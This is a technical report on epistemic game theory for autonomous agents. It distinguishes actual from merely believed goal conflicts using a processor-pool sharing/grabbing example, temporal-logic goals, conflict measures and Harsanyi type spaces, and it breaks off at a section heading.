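# Epistemic game theory for autonomous agents: telling actual conflicts from believed ones

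## What a model of conflict between agents has to contain

Epistemic game theory adds to a game what each player believes about the other players' goals, actions and beliefs. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that picks its own actions in pursuit of goals, such as a self-driving car or a program that schedules computing jobs. When two such agents obstruct each other, their goals may be incompatible, meaning that no course of events satisfies both. Alternatively, one agent may wrongly believe that the other's goal is incompatible with its own. Distinguishing these two causes requires a model that includes the agents' beliefs as well as their goals and actions.

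Suppose two agents run jobs on the same pool of processors. Each can share the pool, taking half, or grab it, reserving everything it can get. An agent that shares while the other grabs gets nothing done. If both grab, their reservations block each other and both sets of jobs run very slowly. Each agent may have wanted the whole pool for itself. Or both may have most wanted to share, and each grabbed only because it expected the other to grab and would not risk ending up with nothing. The log would show the same two grabs in either case. Actions depend on both goals and beliefs, so an engineer reading the log cannot infer an agent's goal from its action without assuming something about its beliefs.

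### Goals, actions and beliefs

A goal is a condition that an agent wants the course of events to meet. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a study of conflicts between vehicles, gives a driving agent a ranked list of goals: avoid collisions, change lane, and drive fast. The agent also has a set of actions, and a strategy is a rule that determines which action it takes for every history it might observe.

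The model has to include beliefs because an agent sees only part of its surroundings. In the vehicle study's running example, car A has an obstacle ahead in its lane while car B approaches from behind in the next lane. A's radar measures B as fast, but its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, measures B as slow. A cannot tell which reading is right, so it considers two possible worlds. A possible world is a complete description of the situation and its possible futures that an agent's evidence does not rule out. If A's goal is only to drive slowly and safely, it can stay in its lane until B has passed, whether B is fast or slow. A strategy like this, which guarantees a goal in every world under consideration, is called a winning strategy. If A's goal is to pull out behind a fast B but ahead of a slow one, it has no winning strategy. As Damm and colleagues point out, a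 strategy that wins in every world A considers may still fail on the road, because A's sensors can be wrong and the real situation may not be among those worlds.

A belief about another agent's goals or actions is a first-order belief, and a belief about its beliefs is a higher-order one. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates these levels with a dinner invitation. Ann e-mails Bob the date, and Bob reads the message. Bob now knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann does not know that Bob knows, since he may not have read the message. Bob replies and Ann reads the reply. Now she knows that he knows, but he does not know that she has seen his reply. Another e-mail would add one more level of knowledge but still leave the next level missing. A telephone call would give them common knowledge, which means that both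 know the date, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The example is about knowledge, but a model of mistaken conflict needs belief, because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. Belief has the same structure as knowledge in this logic. An agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible.

A model of conflict has to include higher-order beliefs as well as first-order ones, because two agents can end up fighting even when each is right about the other's goals. In the processor pool example, suppose both agents want to share and each correctly believes that the other wants to share, but agent A wrongly thinks that B takes A for a grabber. A then expects B to grab in self-defence, so A grabs first and the two fight over the pool.

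### Galtung's triangle

Describing a conflict by its goals, beliefs and actions comes from peace research. Damm and colleagues take the approach from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, whose "conflict triangle" they read as incompatible goals, inconsistent beliefs and opposing actions. They cite his 1969 article *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* for the triangle, but that article deals with personal and structural violence. The triangle appears in his book *Theories of conflict*, which he had written by 1973. He labels its corners A for attitude, B for behaviour and C for contradiction.

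Contradiction is the incompatibility of the parties' goals, and behaviour is what the parties do. Attitude is broader than belief because Galtung includes evaluations as well as cognitions, so it covers hatred as well as false ideas about what the other side wants. The vehicle study keeps only the cognitions. This seems reasonable for machines, since designers can specify what a scheduler takes to be true but would have trouble attributing resentment to it.

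Galtung defines a conflict by the contradiction alone. He warns against confusing it with the hatred and violence that often follow from it, and he draws arrows in both directions between all three corners because each can contribute to the others. But he blurs this division when he writes that a system of actors becomes a conflict system when they stand in each other's way, "or so they may believe". That definition covers both actual and believed incompatibility, which a model of agents has to separate.

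He also separates conflict from frustration. An actor is frustrated when it has too few resources to reach its goal, whereas a conflict requires at least two goals, with the pursuit of one blocking the other. An agent whose job needs 200 processors in a pool of 100 is frustrated, and would remain so even if its rival left. The definition of actual conflict therefore requires that each agent could reach its goals with the other's help, but that the goals of both cannot be reached together. The first condition keeps unreachable goals from counting as conflicts.

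### What epistemic game theory adds

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The standard theory usually assumes that all of this is common knowledge. Such a model can represent an agent that is unsure what another will do, but it cannot represent one that is wrong about what another wants.

Even when everybody knows the payoffs, the predicted outcome of a game depends heavily on unstated beliefs. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show this with a small game. Player a may end the game at once, which gives her 1 and player b 4, or pass the move to b. Player b may then end it with 2 for each, or pass the move back to a, who chooses between an outcome worth 4 to her and one worth 3. Solving the game starts from this last move, where a would take the 4. That would leave b with only 1, so b prefers to stop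 at 2. Player a foresees this and passes, because ending the game immediately would give her only 1. The predicted result is therefore 2 for each.

The prediction that b stops depends on b's payoffs and on b knowing that a is rational, which here means that she picks the higher payoff. Player a can foresee b's move only if she knows that b is rational and that b knows she is rational. The argument therefore needs five assumptions: both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and a knows that b knows she is rational.

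A longer game of this kind needs more layers, so many analyses assume all of them at once. For beliefs, this assumption is called common belief in rationality, which means that every agent believes that all agents choose optimally given their beliefs, believes that all agents believe this, and so on. Epistemic game theory makes such assumptions explicit parts of the model, so a builder can inspect each one and drop those that do not fit the agents.

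In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi published the first of three papers on games with incomplete information, in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. He gave each player a private type, which determines its payoffs and its beliefs about the others. In 1976 Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in "Agreeing to Disagree", so theorists could prove results about an assumption they had mostly left informal. Players in both Harsanyi's and Aumann's work may be uncertain, but they all reason within the same model. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett dropped the shared model. In his hypergames, each player has its own version of the game, which may differ from the other players' versions and from the facts.

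The 2019 vehicle study comes from a different tradition, the logic of knowledge and belief, and considers a machine that must work out from contradictory sensor readings whether it is in conflict with another. Damm and colleagues analyse the conflicts an agent expects but do not compare them with what really happens, though they say their framework would support the comparison. They leave beliefs about the other agent's beliefs to future work. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) addresses the related problem of how a machine should form beliefs, and proves that one can decide whether any way of forming them, consistent with what the machine knows, would let it reach a given goal within a set number of steps.

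### Actual and believed conflict

Setting the facts against one agent's belief gives four cases. The examples again use the processor pool.

| Case | Conflict in fact? | Does A believe in a conflict? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and believed | Yes | Yes | A and B each want the whole pool, and A knows it |
| Unnoticed | Yes | No | A wants to share; B wants the whole pool, but A thinks B is content with half |
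| Mistaken | No | Yes | Both want to share, but A thinks B wants the whole pool |
| No conflict | No | No | Both want to share, and A knows it |

Each agent needs its own copy of this table. In the unnoticed case, B may know about the conflict, which then belongs in the top row of B's table. The table also treats belief as yes or no, so an agent that gives a conflict a probability of 0.3 falls between the rows.

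Galtung has an almost identical-looking table of "objective" and "subjective" conflict, but he defines the terms differently. His objective conflicts come from the structure of a society, in which one group may exploit another whether or not anyone has noticed, while his subjective conflicts come from the goals people consciously hold. He therefore treats a purely subjective conflict as a real clash of values between equal parties. Neither party is mistaken, so his table has no place for the case that matters most here, in which agents believe they are in conflict but are not.

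*Resolution of Conflict*, by the social psychologist Morton Deutsch (1973), comes closer. It classifies conflicts by how the objective state of affairs relates to the parties' perception of it. A true (or "veridical") conflict exists and the parties see it correctly; a latent conflict exists, but the parties don't experience it as one; a false conflict has no basis outside their misperception. These match the first three rows of the table fairly well, but Deutsch's list also includes contingent conflicts, which an outside factor can affect, according to ADR Times' *Morton's Resolution Model*. Suppose two agents each want a whole pool of processors, and a second pool is idle. They are in conflict only as long as neither knows about the second pool. In the terms used here, the builder has to decide whether moving to the second pool is among the agents' actions. If it is, the goals were compatible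 from the start and the conflict was a mistaken one.

One argument against labels like "false" comes from Galtung's distrust of a related notion, the "unreal" conflict, in which hostility is supposedly aimed at the wrong target. He argued that the party on top readily calls a conflict unreal because it has an interest in treating a grievance as confusion. His example is a director who tells himself that his angry workers are really upset about their breakfast. The same concern applies to calling a conflict mistaken. This is a claim about the goals of both agents, and the word of the agent that benefits from the present arrangement is poor evidence for it.

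### The running example in numbers

Two kinds of agent are enough to produce all four cases. Each agent either shares (S) or grabs (G). The table gives an agent's payoff for each pair of actions, with its own action first, so GS means "I grab, the other shares".

| Outcome | Payoff to a sharing type | Payoff to a grabbing type |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 4 | 4 |
| GS | 3 | 5 |
| GG | 2 | 2 |
| SG | 0 | 0 |

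The two types differ in a single entry. A grabbing type does best when it has the pool to itself, while a sharing type prefers that both agents work, perhaps because its own jobs need the other's results. The sharing type therefore values a successful grab at 3 instead of 5. In a model that uses payoffs, an agent's goal is to reach the outcome it ranks highest, which is SS for the sharing type and GS for the grabbing type. This is convenient, but Galtung noticed that game theory usually projects all of an actor's goals onto one scale of utility, so a payoff of 2 does not show which of an agent's goals has failed.

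### Conflict and clash

Conflict is a relation between agents' goals, and it can exist before any agent acts. This report calls the outcome of the agents' actions a clash if those actions defeat at least one agent's goal, whatever the cause.

Two sharing types that both grab have clashed without any conflict between them. But if two agents' goals cannot be met together and both agents keep them, any outcome is a clash, because at least one agent misses its goal. A clash can also look orderly in the log. When two grabbing types both share, each collects 4 but misses the 5 it wanted.

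Traffic engineers use the word "conflict" differently. Damm and colleagues quote a definition of a traffic conflict as an observable situation in which road users approach each other so closely that they will collide unless somebody changes course. This suits a researcher who counts near misses at a junction, but it covers only what a camera can record. TRANSCEND, a peace organisation that Galtung founded, warns that people who confuse conflict with violence overlook a clash of goals until violence starts, and declare peace as soon as it stops. An engineer who watches the processor pool only for blocked reservations makes the same mistake.

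A clash can also change the agents' goals in their next encounter. Galtung describes how escalating behaviour creates new incompatibilities, as when one party comes to want to hurt the other, who wants to be left alone. Two agents can therefore start in the mistaken row of the table and move to the top row, so a verdict on their conflict holds only for the time when it was reached.

### The order of work

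A model of conflict between agents has to include each agent's goals and actions, because whether a conflict actually exists depends only on these. It also has to include each agent's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, to whatever depth the case requires. We can then test whether a conflict exists and whether the agents believe one does, and compare the answers. We can also use the goals and beliefs to predict what each agent will do and whether they will clash.

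In practice nobody tells the builder the agents' goals and beliefs, so the next task is inference, which reverses prediction by working back from the observed behaviour to the combinations of goal and belief that would have produced it. Choosing a remedy comes last because it depends on the diagnosis. Credible information about the other agent's goals can end a mistaken conflict, but if both agents really do want the whole pool, telling each other everything won't change that, and one of them will have to give something up.

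## Writing down goals and actions, and testing whether the goals can be met together

An actual conflict depends only on goals and actions, so a builder can test for one first, without modeling beliefs. The builder picks a language for the goals, describes how actions change the world, and then looks for a course of events that meets both agents' goals.

### Three ways to state a goal

A rule such as "never collide" covers every moment of a drive, so a list of acceptable final positions cannot express it. Damm and colleagues write goals of this kind in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on a run, which is an endless sequence of states of the world, one for each time step. "Always p" holds on a run if p is true in every state, and "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one. "Never collide" becomes "always: no collision", and the wish to change lane becomes "eventually: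 in the left lane". Conditions can also be nested, so a scheduler might have the goal "always: if a job is waiting, then eventually that job has finished".

Temporal logic suits safety rules and tasks with a definite end, where a run either satisfies the goal or violates it. It is less suited to goals about proportions. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, suggest the goal that a vehicle prioritize environmental concerns over driving efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. Plain temporal logic cannot compare total distances, so this goal needs a numerical measure.

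An agent that cannot reach all its goals also needs some way to compare partial successes. Damm and colleagues give each agent a weight function, which assigns a number to every set of goals. Weighting sets can capture how goals depend on each other, which adding up a separate weight for each goal cannot. Suppose an agent's two goals are to clean a data set and to analyse it, and the analysis is worthless without the cleaning. The weights could be 5 for finishing only the cleaning, 0 for finishing only the analysis and 8 for finishing both. Separate weights of 5 and 0 would give only 5 for finishing both. The drawback is that the list of weights can get long, since ten goals have 1,024 subsets.

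In *Wat is a Joint Goal?* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre only require agents to rank their desires by importance. Each desire is a rule of the form "if x, then I want y". A decision leaves a rule unreached if its expected consequences include x but not y. To compare two decisions, the agent finds the most important rule that only one of them leaves unreached, and rejects the decision that leaves it unreached. Such a ranking is short and easy to check, but it cannot express that three minor goals together outweigh a major one.

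Payoffs give each agent a number for each outcome. They suit resources that come in amounts, such as processor time, and they can be averaged over chance events. To test for a conflict, however, the builder has to turn the numbers back into a goal, such as reaching the agent's top-ranked outcome in the processor pool.

### From actions to runs

A state has to include everything the goals refer to. For the pool, it might include the number of processors each agent holds and the work left in each job. In Damm and colleagues' model, an action by A, an action by B and an event in the environment happen simultaneously and together move the world to its next state. The environment is everything outside the two agents, including any other agents. In the pool, an environmental event might be a processor failing or a new job arriving.

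A joint strategy fixes the actions of both agents, but it can still lead to different runs because the environment may vary. It wins only if every run satisfies the goal. If the environment never varies, a joint strategy produces exactly one run, so the builder only has to find one run that satisfies the goal.

A program can carry out this search. Damm and colleagues write a logical formula that describes a run that follows a given strategy and violates the goal. They pass the formula to a solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make it true. If no such values exist, every run satisfies the goal and the strategy wins. They tried this on a toy two-lane highway where cars hop from position to position. The formula has a separate copy of every variable for each time step, and the number of copies has to be finite, so the program only examines runs up to a fixed horizon.

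### The test for an actual conflict

Written as a test, the definition of actual conflict has three conditions, which Damm and colleagues state for two agents with complete information:

1. A can reach its goals if B does what A asks.
2. B can reach its goals if A does what B asks.
3. No joint strategy reaches the goals of both.

The processor pool has only four joint actions, so we can apply the test by hand.

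| Pair | Outcome A wants | Outcome B wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sharing types | Both share | Both share | No conflict |
| A sharing, B grabbing | Both share | A shares, B grabs | Conflict |
| Two grabbing types | A grabs, B shares | A shares, B grabs | Conflict |

In every row, each agent could get its favourite outcome if the other cooperated, but only the two sharing types can both get their favourites at once.

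The two grabbing types are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gets more from one action whatever the other does, but both get less if both take it than if neither does. Grabbing gives an agent 5 instead of 4 if the other shares, and 2 instead of 0 if the other grabs. If both therefore grab, they get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would have got by sharing.

The result depends on the minimum payoff the builder counts as meeting each goal. If each grabbing type's goal were a payoff of at least 4, mutual sharing would satisfy both and there would be no conflict. The builder cannot tell from the payoff table which goal is right. If half the pool is enough to finish the jobs on time, the lower threshold describes the agents better. If the agents will keep trying for the last point, the top outcome is the safer choice of goal, because the lower threshold would leave out a reason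 for them to grab.

### Stricter and looser notions of conflict

Zero-sum opposition is a much stricter condition. In a zero-sum game, one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so the payoffs have the same total at every outcome. Even two grabbing types do not meet it, since their payoffs total 8 when both share and 4 when both grab. A builder who looked only for zero-sum opposition would find no conflict in the processor pool.

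Rakow and colleagues, who build on the 2019 vehicle study, define conflict more loosely, as a situation in which agents, given their beliefs, cannot identify a dominant strategy. A dominant strategy is one that does better than every alternative. In their example, two vehicles approach a narrowing road, and each wants to proceed without a collision. Neither can do this safely unless they agree on who yields, so the paper counts this as a conflict. Under the three conditions, the conflict is real if "proceed" means getting through without slowing down, but not if it means getting through eventually, because one car can wait and both still reach their goals.

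Using the absence of a dominant action, judged by payoffs, as the test for conflict almost reverses the results for the pool. Two grabbing types each have a dominant action, grabbing, so both can decide easily. A sharing type has none, because it does best to share with a sharer and grab from a grabber. The test is useful for identifying agents that need information about each other, but it is a poor way to tell whether their goals are compatible.

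Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), also consider cost. They describe a goal as a set of acceptable final states and give it a worth, which is the highest cost the agent will bear to reach it. Two agents may then fail to reach their goals together because no state satisfies both goals, no available actions lead to such a state, or the cost of reaching one exceeds what the agents will bear.

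They call a situation cooperative if both agents do better together than either would alone. In a compromise situation, both would rather be alone, but a deal that achieves both goals is still better for them than leaving the world as it is. Some situations are cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. In a conflict situation, no deal is acceptable to both.

The examples use blocks in three numbered slots, where picking up or putting down a block costs 1. A white block is in slot 1 and a black one in slot 2. One agent wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Working alone, either agent would need four operations, because it would first have to move the other block. If they work together, each picks up one block and puts it down in its new slot at a cost of 2, which makes this a cooperative situation.

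Suppose that each agent wants its block in the same new slot as before, but resting on another block. Either agent alone needs only two operations, because it can use the other agent's block as a base. To satisfy both, the agents have to fetch two grey blocks from slot 3 as new bases. The lowest-cost plan has a total cost of 8, with one role costing 6 and the other 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that, if the agents may draw lots for the roles, an acceptable deal exists exactly when some plan meets two conditions. The worths must add up to at least the plan's total cost, and the smaller worth must be at least the cost of the lower-cost role. Worths of 3 and 6 meet both conditions, so the situation is a compromise. With worths of 3 and 4, the same goals produce a conflict because the worths add up to only 7.

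These labels fit the processor pool only loosely, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein's goals are all or nothing. Suppose an agent that has the pool to itself gets its payoff for a successful grab, and both agents grab if they fail to agree. A sharing type then prefers sharing the pool (a payoff of 4) to having it alone (3). A grabbing type prefers having it alone (5) to sharing it (4), but still prefers sharing to both agents grabbing.

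| Notion | Two sharing types | One of each | Two grabbing types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum opposition | No | No | No |
| Incompatible best outcomes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent without a dominant action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zlotkin and Rosenschein's class | Cooperative | Cooperative for one, compromise for the other | Compromise |

The two grabbing types can be labelled both "conflict" and "compromise" because they cannot both have what they most want, but agreeing to share would leave both better off than fighting.

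### Measuring the degree of conflict

A yes-or-no test treats a small difference of interests like a complete opposition. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, offer a way to separate the two ingredients of a game. If the payoffs at an outcome are a and b, the common-interest part gives both players the average, (a + b)/2. The zero-sum part gives the first player (a − b)/2 and the second player the same amount with the opposite sign. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. For two grabbing types, the split looks like this, with A's number first:

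| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A shares, B grabs | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| A grabs, B shares | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Both grab | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is difficult because both agents should share according to the common-interest part of the game but grab according to the zero-sum part. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a shorter paper on the same method, points out that every two-player game has exactly one such split, so the builder has no choices to make in calculating it.

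Kalai and Kalai use the split to find a fair division between players who can pay each other. Each player gets the highest value of the common-interest part plus what that player can secure in the zero-sum part. Two grabbing types therefore get 4 + 0 each. In the shorter paper's example, the highest common-interest value is 340 and the zero-sum part is worth 100 to the stronger player, so the stronger player gets 440 and the other gets 240.

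This division comes to 4 each for all three pairs in the processor pool, so it does not measure conflict. A builder who wants a score can instead compare how widely the common-interest and zero-sum parts vary across the outcomes. For two grabbing types, the common-interest part ranges over 2 points and the zero-sum part over 5, so the zero-sum part accounts for 71 per cent of the combined range. That share is 62 per cent for a mixed pair and 55 per cent for two sharing types.

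The order is sensible, but the last figure shows that the score can be high even when there is no conflict. For two sharing types, more than half of the variation is zero-sum, because either could still hurt the other by grabbing. The score reflects how much is at stake between the agents if things go wrong, so a builder should read it alongside the three conditions. It also requires payoffs in a common unit such as money, because doubling all of one agent's payoffs changes the split without changing that agent's preferences.

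The method is also limited to two players, because Kalai and Kalai's division relies on what a player can secure in a zero-sum game, and the theory they use defines this only for two. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's for two.

### Misalignment in a population

The operator of a computing pool shared by hundreds of agents may want a single figure for how much their goals conflict. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. It is calculated separately for each problem area, meaning a subject on which agents may have goals. Each pair of goals gets a conflict value between 0 (fully compatible) and 1 (mutually exclusive), and each agent gives the area a weight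 between 0 and 1. The score for a pair of agents is the conflict value of their goals multiplied by the square root of the product of their weights. The score for an area is the average over all pairs, and the overall score is the average over all areas.

One of their case studies involves a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation program. For groceries, all three pairs of goals have a conflict value of 0.1, and the area scores 0.09. For household items, the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying while the program maximises the value of each purchase, and only this pair has a conflict value of 0.9. The household area scores 0.42, which makes the overall score 0.26. The same agents can be nearly aligned in one area and much less aligned in another.

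Suppose ten agents, all with full weights, use the processor pool, and seven are sharing types and three are grabbing types. They form 45 pairs, and only the 21 pairs of sharing types are free of conflict, so the misalignment score is 24/45, or 0.53. The builder has to include the owner in each goal, as in "A has the whole pool" and "B has the whole pool", because Kierans and colleagues set the conflict value to 0 whenever two agents hold the same goal. If every grabbing type were given the goal "have the whole pool", the three pairs of grabbing types would count as perfectly aligned and the score would fall to 0.47.

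Averaging over problem areas can also hide a serious conflict. In a second case study, Kierans and colleagues compare an autonomous vehicle with a pedestrian in eight areas, such as collisions and red lights. They take the vehicle's weights from the penalties in a driving simulator and estimate the pedestrian's. With these weights, a vehicle and a pedestrian in complete conflict over collisions with pedestrians would score 0.70 in that area. Complete conflict in all eight areas would give them an overall score of only 0.21, because both give little weight to most of the other areas.

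In both case studies, Kierans and colleagues use judgement to assign the conflict values that this measure takes as inputs, so the scores are only as good as those judgements. In a system with known actions, a builder could instead set these values with the three-condition test. The measure also describes a single moment and ignores differences in power between agents.

### Errors that produce false conflicts

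The test can give the wrong answer if the builder describes the wrong problem, even when every calculation is correct. One common error is to enter a means as a goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a couple who share one car and both need to get to work. Each person's best plan alone is to take the car. No joint strategy satisfies both goals if the builder enters them as "take the car", but if they are entered as "be at work", the husband can drop his wife off on the way, or one of them can call a taxi. A builder can catch this error by asking whether the agent would still want the thing if its purpose were achieved another way. By that standard, even the lane change in Damm and colleagues' highway example looks like a means, since car A mainly needs to get past the obstacle.

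If the horizon is too short, goals that the agents could all meet by waiting appear to conflict. In another example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, three agents share a resource that two can use at a time. Two of them need it for two time units each and the third needs it for three, for a total of seven. Three time steps provide only six, so a model with this horizon contains no plan that satisfies everyone. With a fourth step, such a plan exists. Builders have a reason to keep the horizon short, because the number of cases grows quickly with each step. Two agents with two actions each have 64 possible sequences of joint actions over three steps and more than a million over ten. For a goal such as "never collide", a short horizon can cause the opposite error of missing a real conflict, because the collision may come after the last step the program examines.

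Leaving an action out of the model can make a solvable problem look unsolvable or look like too much work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this by splitting the action of moving a block into picking it up and putting it down. Reversing a stack of two blocks takes four whole moves. If two agents can each hold a block, they need only two pickups and two putdowns, which is the work of two moves. Agents willing to do three moves' worth of work would conflict in the coarser model but could agree in the finer one. In the processor pool, the missing action might be pausing a job, without which two agents cannot take turns.

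Sometimes the builder has thought of an action but does not know whether the agents can take it. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) separates options that are absent from a decision maker's model from options that are present but have an unknown status. This suggests running the test both with and without the doubtful action. If the results differ, the builder should first find out whether the agents can take it.

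Assuming a hostile environment is the hardest of these errors to notice, because the assumption follows from the definition of a winning strategy. Suppose the pool has 100 processors and each agent has a job that needs 50. If the model allows a processor to fail at any time, no joint strategy guarantees that both jobs run, although each agent could secure 50 processors with the other's help. All three conditions hold, so this counts as a conflict even if processors fail once in ten years. Damm and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe a fully adversarial environment as usually "a bold abstraction". The builder can weaken the goals to "run the job, provided that no processor fails", or use probabilities if failures are common enough to matter.

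Mistakes in the goals can also hide a conflict. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that overtakes cyclists at a legal distance but still frightens them. If the model doesn't include the cyclists' comfort as a goal, it contains no conflict. The researchers recommend starting with rough assumptions about what each party values and generating situations in which these values conflict. The builder then shows the situations to the people affected and corrects the model. In this example, cyclists might mention splash water and noise, which the designers may not have considered.

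### Compatible goals with a bad outcome every time

If two agents pass the test, some joint strategy satisfies both of them. They may still never play it, which is an old observation in research on multi-agent systems. For example, two sharing types that follow the cautious rule of choosing the action with the best worst case will both grab in every encounter, because sharing risks a payoff of 0.

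The narrowing road has the opposite difficulty, because there are two good solutions and the cars have to settle on the same one. If both are programmed always to give way to an approaching car, they wait forever, and if both are programmed never to give way, they collide. The goals and available actions are the same in each case, so a model containing only these cannot predict whether the cars will wait, collide or get through.

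## Representing beliefs with types and belief hierarchies

To predict what two agents will do, the builder has to model their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. An agent's belief hierarchy is the complete series of these beliefs, one for each level. The series is infinite, so it can't be written out in full, but Harsanyi's types represent all of it in a small table.

### A type space for the processor pool

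A type space specifies the possible types of each agent and gives each type a payoff function and a probability distribution over the other agent's types. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes a type as an agent's "tastes and thoughts".

The processor pool has had two types so far, which differ only in their payoffs. Agents that want to share can also differ in their beliefs, so the builder has to divide the sharing type into several. The version below divides it into four, trusting, wary-1, wary-2 and wary-3, all with the sharing type's payoffs. Each row gives the probabilities that an agent of that type assigns to the other agent's possible types.

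| Agent's own type | Grabbing | Trusting | Wary-1 | Wary-2 | Wary-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wary-1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wary-2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wary-3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A trusting agent is certain that the other is trusting too. A wary-1 agent thinks the other may be a grabbing type. A wary-2 agent does not, but it thinks the other may be wary-1, and a wary-3 agent thinks the other may be wary-2. The grabbing type also needs a row, although its beliefs do not affect its choice.

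Textbooks often explain a type space with a story in which chance draws a type for each agent, and each agent then learns only its own. Battigalli warns that this story is a metaphor. Using a type space doesn't require assuming that the agents started out equally ignorant and then learned their types. This matters for machines because two schedulers from different companies may never have shared a starting point.

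### Reading off the belief hierarchy

First-order beliefs here are about the other agent's payoffs. The builder finds them by adding up the probabilities of all types with grabbing payoffs in each row. The sum is 0.4 for a wary-1 agent and 0 for every other type.

For second-order beliefs, the builder replaces each type at the top of the table with its payoffs and first-order belief, then adds up the probabilities again. A wary-2 agent gives probability 0.6 to facing an agent that wants to share and is certain that its opponent does too. It gives 0.4 to facing one that wants to share but sees a 0.4 probability that its opponent is a grabbing type. A wary-3 agent has the same second-order beliefs as a trusting one, because the trusting and wary-2 agents it might face have the same payoffs and first-order beliefs. The wary-3 and trusting agents first differ at the third order, where the wary-3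 agent gives 0.4 to facing an agent with the wary-2 agent's second-order beliefs. The number in each name is the order at which the agent's beliefs first differ from a trusting agent's. The builder can repeat this step indefinitely, so the 25 numbers in the table determine infinitely many levels of belief.

A higher-order belief has to cover combinations, such as what the other agent will do together with what it believes. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explain why separate beliefs about each are not enough, and their argument also applies to the pool. Suppose A knows that B wants to share, and gives probability 1/2 to B sharing and 1/2 to B expecting A to share. These probabilities do not determine whether A considers B rational. A may think that B shares whenever B expects A to share, which would be sensible, or that B shares whenever B expects A to grab, which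 would leave B with nothing.

Using types to represent beliefs does not, in principle, exclude any belief an agent could have. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which contains every possible belief hierarchy whose levels agree with one another. As Lorini (2019) summarises in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, they proved that, under certain technical assumptions, every type space fits inside the universal one without any change to the facts or to the agents' hierarchies.

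A small table excludes some beliefs, as Dekel and Siniscalchi point out. In the table above, no agent assigns probability 0.2 to facing a grabbing type. Using it therefore means assuming that neither agent has this belief, that neither thinks the other might have it, and so on. A builder can check how much this assumption matters by adding types and seeing whether the predictions change.

*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) also gives a recipe for converting a type space into a model with possible worlds. If a world specifies both agents' types, the pool has 25 worlds. An agent knows its own type, which leaves five worlds, and its row in the table gives each of these a probability. An agent then believes a statement, in the yes-or-no sense, if it gives the statement probability 1, which means the statement is true in every world the agent gives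 a positive probability. By this standard, a wary-1 agent believes neither that the other agent wants to share nor that it wants to grab. An agent's beliefs about the other's beliefs depend on what the other would believe in each world. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is on his way to meet Alice and does not know whether she is late. In both of the worlds he considers possible, Alice knows whether she is late, so Bob knows that she knows.

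Lorini constructs the worlds from each agent's stored list of statements, which resembles how a program might keep its beliefs. A world is possible for an agent if every statement on its list is true there. This avoids building the hierarchy level by level, but checking whether a given statement holds in the universal model is much harder than in a model with explicitly listed worlds.

### Rational choice and the two-thirds threshold

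An action is rational for a type if no other action has a higher expected payoff given that type's beliefs. Let q be the probability that an agent in the pool assigns to the other agent sharing. A sharing type gets 4 from sharing if the other agent shares and 0 if the other agent grabs, so its expected payoff from sharing is 4q. Its expected payoff from grabbing is 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Sharing is therefore rational when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3. If a sharing type assigns a probability above 1/3 to the other agent grabbing, only grabbing is rational.

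A grabbing type has no such threshold, because grabbing is its dominant action.

Suppose A is wary-1 and expects sharing types to share. It assigns probability 0.4 to B being a grabbing type, so q is 0.6. The expected payoff is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for sharing and 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 for grabbing, so A grabs. If B is in fact trusting and shares, A gets 3 and B gets nothing, although both wanted the outcome where they share and get 4 each.

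This calculation assumes that A can predict what each type of B will do. Common belief in rationality provides a basis for such predictions. In Dekel and Siniscalchi's version, believing something means giving it probability 1. Because beliefs can be false, common belief in rationality alone does not restrict what agents do, so a prediction also needs the assumption that the agents are rational. Dekel and Siniscalchi treat the two assumptions together as a benchmark, as economists do with perfect competition, without claiming that they describe real players accurately.

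### Eliminating actions round by round

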